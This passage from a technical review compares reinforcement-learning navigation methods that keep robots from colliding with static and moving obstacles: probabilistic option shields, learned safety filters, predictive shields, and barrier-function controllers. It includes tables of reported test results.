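$$\Pi^{+}(o\mid s)=\frac{P(\text{safe}\mid s,o)\,\Pi(o\mid s)}{\sum_{o'}P(\text{safe}\mid s,o')\,\Pi(o'\mid s)}$$

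Suppose one option is safe with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.5. If the learner would choose each half the time, the shield lowers the chance of the riskier one from 50% to 36%. But if the learner would choose the riskier option 99% of the time, the shield lowers this only to 98%. The shield blocks an option completely only if its estimated probability of being safe is zero.

Ascari and colleagues tested this on two maps of a simulated city, where a vehicle on a grid had to reach a goal without driving into pedestrians or, on the larger map, a military zone. Each of the four options drove the vehicle to the next intersection in one direction. On the smaller map, the vehicle sometimes repeated its previous move instead of making the chosen one, as if it had inertia, and a shield that looked only one step ahead often reacted too late. The option shield had 75% fewer violations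 than the one-step shield when it learned during training, and 98% fewer when it had learned beforehand. Compared with a Lagrangian learner that chose from the same options, the reductions were 80% and 99%. The learner still found a nearly optimal policy. Learning beforehand requires a separate phase of data collection, so the smaller reductions are a better guide for a robot that has to learn everything in the real world.

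The tests assumed correct safety rules and noise-free sensors, so they do not show how well the shield performs under the errors that affect the SEMDP. A safety critic could still complement a planner well. It would learn from what happened after each subgoal, including any errors by the solver or the tracking controller, and steer the learner away from subgoals that the planner handles badly. Like a cost penalty, it would need a measure of safety that doesn't come from the planner's map. Subgoals are also continuous, so the program would have to estimate the sum in the formula by sampling.

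A planner can also be cautious where its knowledge is poor. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026), the program learns a model of the robot's physics and trains a safety filter inside it. The model consists of several networks, and the filter treats regions where their predictions disagree too much as off limits. More data makes the networks agree over a larger region, so the filter gradually becomes less restrictive. On two simulated tasks, the method reduced failures during training by at least a factor of 100 compared with established methods. Eisele and colleagues acknowledge that the filter's safety carries over to the real environment only as far as the model is accurate. For an SEMDP, the equivalent would be a wider margin around obstacles whose positions are uncertain.

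The table compares these designs with the original SEMDP.

| Design | The learner chooses | What the safety argument covers | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | a subgoal | the whole path, if the planner and controller make no errors | simulated pushing tasks and a real arm, static obstacles |
| RTS | parameters of a short trajectory | the whole trajectory and a stop, within a known tracking error | simulated cart, car and quadrotor, static obstacles |
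| Tsai and colleagues | a set of feedback gains | each set of gains on its own | simulated quadcopter hover |
| Ascari and colleagues | a drive to the next intersection | no guarantee, only a learned probability | two grid maps |
| Eisele and colleagues | a motor command | behaviour in the learned model, with high probability | two simulated control tasks |
| Hajizadeh and colleagues | a subgoal | no overall guarantee, because most barrier conditions are soft | simulated navigation, moving obstacles |

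RTS comes closest to fixing the SEMDP's main weakness while keeping subgoals or something like them. The learned methods need less prior knowledge, but rare dangers are still hard to learn about.

### Obstacles that move

Yang and colleagues leave moving obstacles for future work. Their planner assumes every obstacle will stay where the robot last detected it, but planning is slow enough that an obstacle could move well away from that position before the path is ready. Stopping is also not a reliable fallback when obstacles move, since a person or vehicle may run into a stationary robot.

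The planning problem needs only a small change to account for moving obstacles. The planner can compare each waypoint with an obstacle's predicted position when the robot should get there, instead of the obstacle's current position. But the robot then has to arrive on time, and the SEMDP's tracking controller ignores the planned speeds. A robot that is a second late may hit an obstacle it was supposed to pass in front of.

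A strict guarantee requires the planner to allow for everything the obstacle might do. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) defines safety with a separate set of safe states for each future time step. An action is acceptable only if every state it could lead to lets a fallback controller keep the robot safe from the next time step onwards. For a pedestrian who can walk at 1.5 metres per second in any direction, the planner would have to avoid a circle whose radius grows by 1.5 metres every second, reaching 3 metres after two seconds. In a crowded room, the robot would soon have nowhere to go.

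Road traffic is somewhat easier, because vehicles mostly stay in lanes. Wang and Althoff describe a safety layer for automated driving that predicts the space other vehicles will occupy and keeps a fail-safe trajectory ready while the vehicle follows the learner's intended one. This extends the logic of RTS to moving obstacles, but it depends on predictions that cover what other drivers do.

Hajizadeh and colleagues use a less cautious prediction, in which each obstacle keeps its current velocity. Their barrier function allows for accelerations of up to 0.16 metres per second squared, which could move an obstacle 0.18 metres from its predicted position by the end of the 1.5-second plan. Replanning every 0.1 seconds corrects most of this error. The table compares the success rate of their full system with that of the same type of controller driving straight towards the final goal without a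 learner, over 100 episodes per scenario.

| Scenario | Fixed obstacles | Moving obstacles | With learned subgoals | Without a learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slalom | 6 | 0 | 98% | 100% |
| Mixed | 3 | 3 | 96% | 82% |
| Noisy sensing and motion | 3 | 4 | 77% | 61% |
| Dense, six moving | 4 | 6 | 60% | 56% |
| Dense, seven moving | 4 | 7 | 56% | 43% |

The learned subgoals helped when obstacles moved but made no useful difference when all of them stood still. Overall, the full system collided or left the permitted area in 19.2% of episodes. Removing the barrier function raised this to 30.8% but cut the controller's average computing time from about 36 to 5 milliseconds.

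The controller has a collision rate of nearly one in five despite its explicit safety constraints, partly because most of its barrier conditions are soft, so the solver can violate them for a penalty when no solution satisfies them all. The solver still failed in 3.9% of calls, or about four times in a ten-second run. When it fails, the system tries a simpler controller and then brakes, and neither fallback has the barrier function's guarantee. The simulated obstacles also do not react to the robot, whereas people would often step aside, so the collision rate might be lower in a real corridor. Hajizadeh and colleagues have not yet tested the system on a physical robot.

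Other recent systems change the safety information the learner receives. In *Hierarchical Learning-Enhanced MPC for Safe Crowd Navigation with Heterogeneous Constraints* (2025), the learner also picks local goals for a planner, but the state includes the path the robot is currently following. During training, the program simulates the surroundings several steps ahead along that path, records rewards for safety at each step, and then resets the simulator to where it started. The learner therefore gets feedback on a path's safety before the robot has followed it. This feedback is more informative than a penalty after a collision, but it requires a simulator that can return to an earlier state.

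*DODGER* (2026) trains a policy without the planner's protection. The policy's own actions drive the robot, while a barrier function designed for moving obstacles only supplies safer reference actions and measures how well the policy meets the constraint. The aim is for the policy to learn the constraint itself, so that it doesn't have to rely on online correction alone. An SEMDP learner, by contrast, is protected from the start but gets no information about the constraint. A system could combine the two approaches by keeping the planner in control and using its constraint values as an extra training signal.

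The dissertation *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) aims to make reachability fast enough for unfamiliar places with moving obstacles by training a function to estimate, from the robot's current observations, whether the robot can still stay safe. A planner can require its path to end in a state where this function is positive, which protects the robot after the plan ends, as a final stop does among static obstacles. But a learned function can have the wrong sign near the boundary between safe and unsafe states, so the dissertation examines which safety properties the function's structure can guarantee despite such errors and which are supported only by tests.

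Tests alone are weak evidence of safety, because dangerous cases are rare and moving obstacles can combine in many ways. The survey *Learning-Based Motion Planning for Dynamic Environments* (2026) argues that success and collision rates cannot fully show whether a learned planner will stay safe in rare or adversarial conditions. It recommends combining learned policies with formal methods such as reachability analysis and barrier functions. The results of Hajizadeh and colleagues add the practical condition that the formal constraints must still hold when the solver fails.
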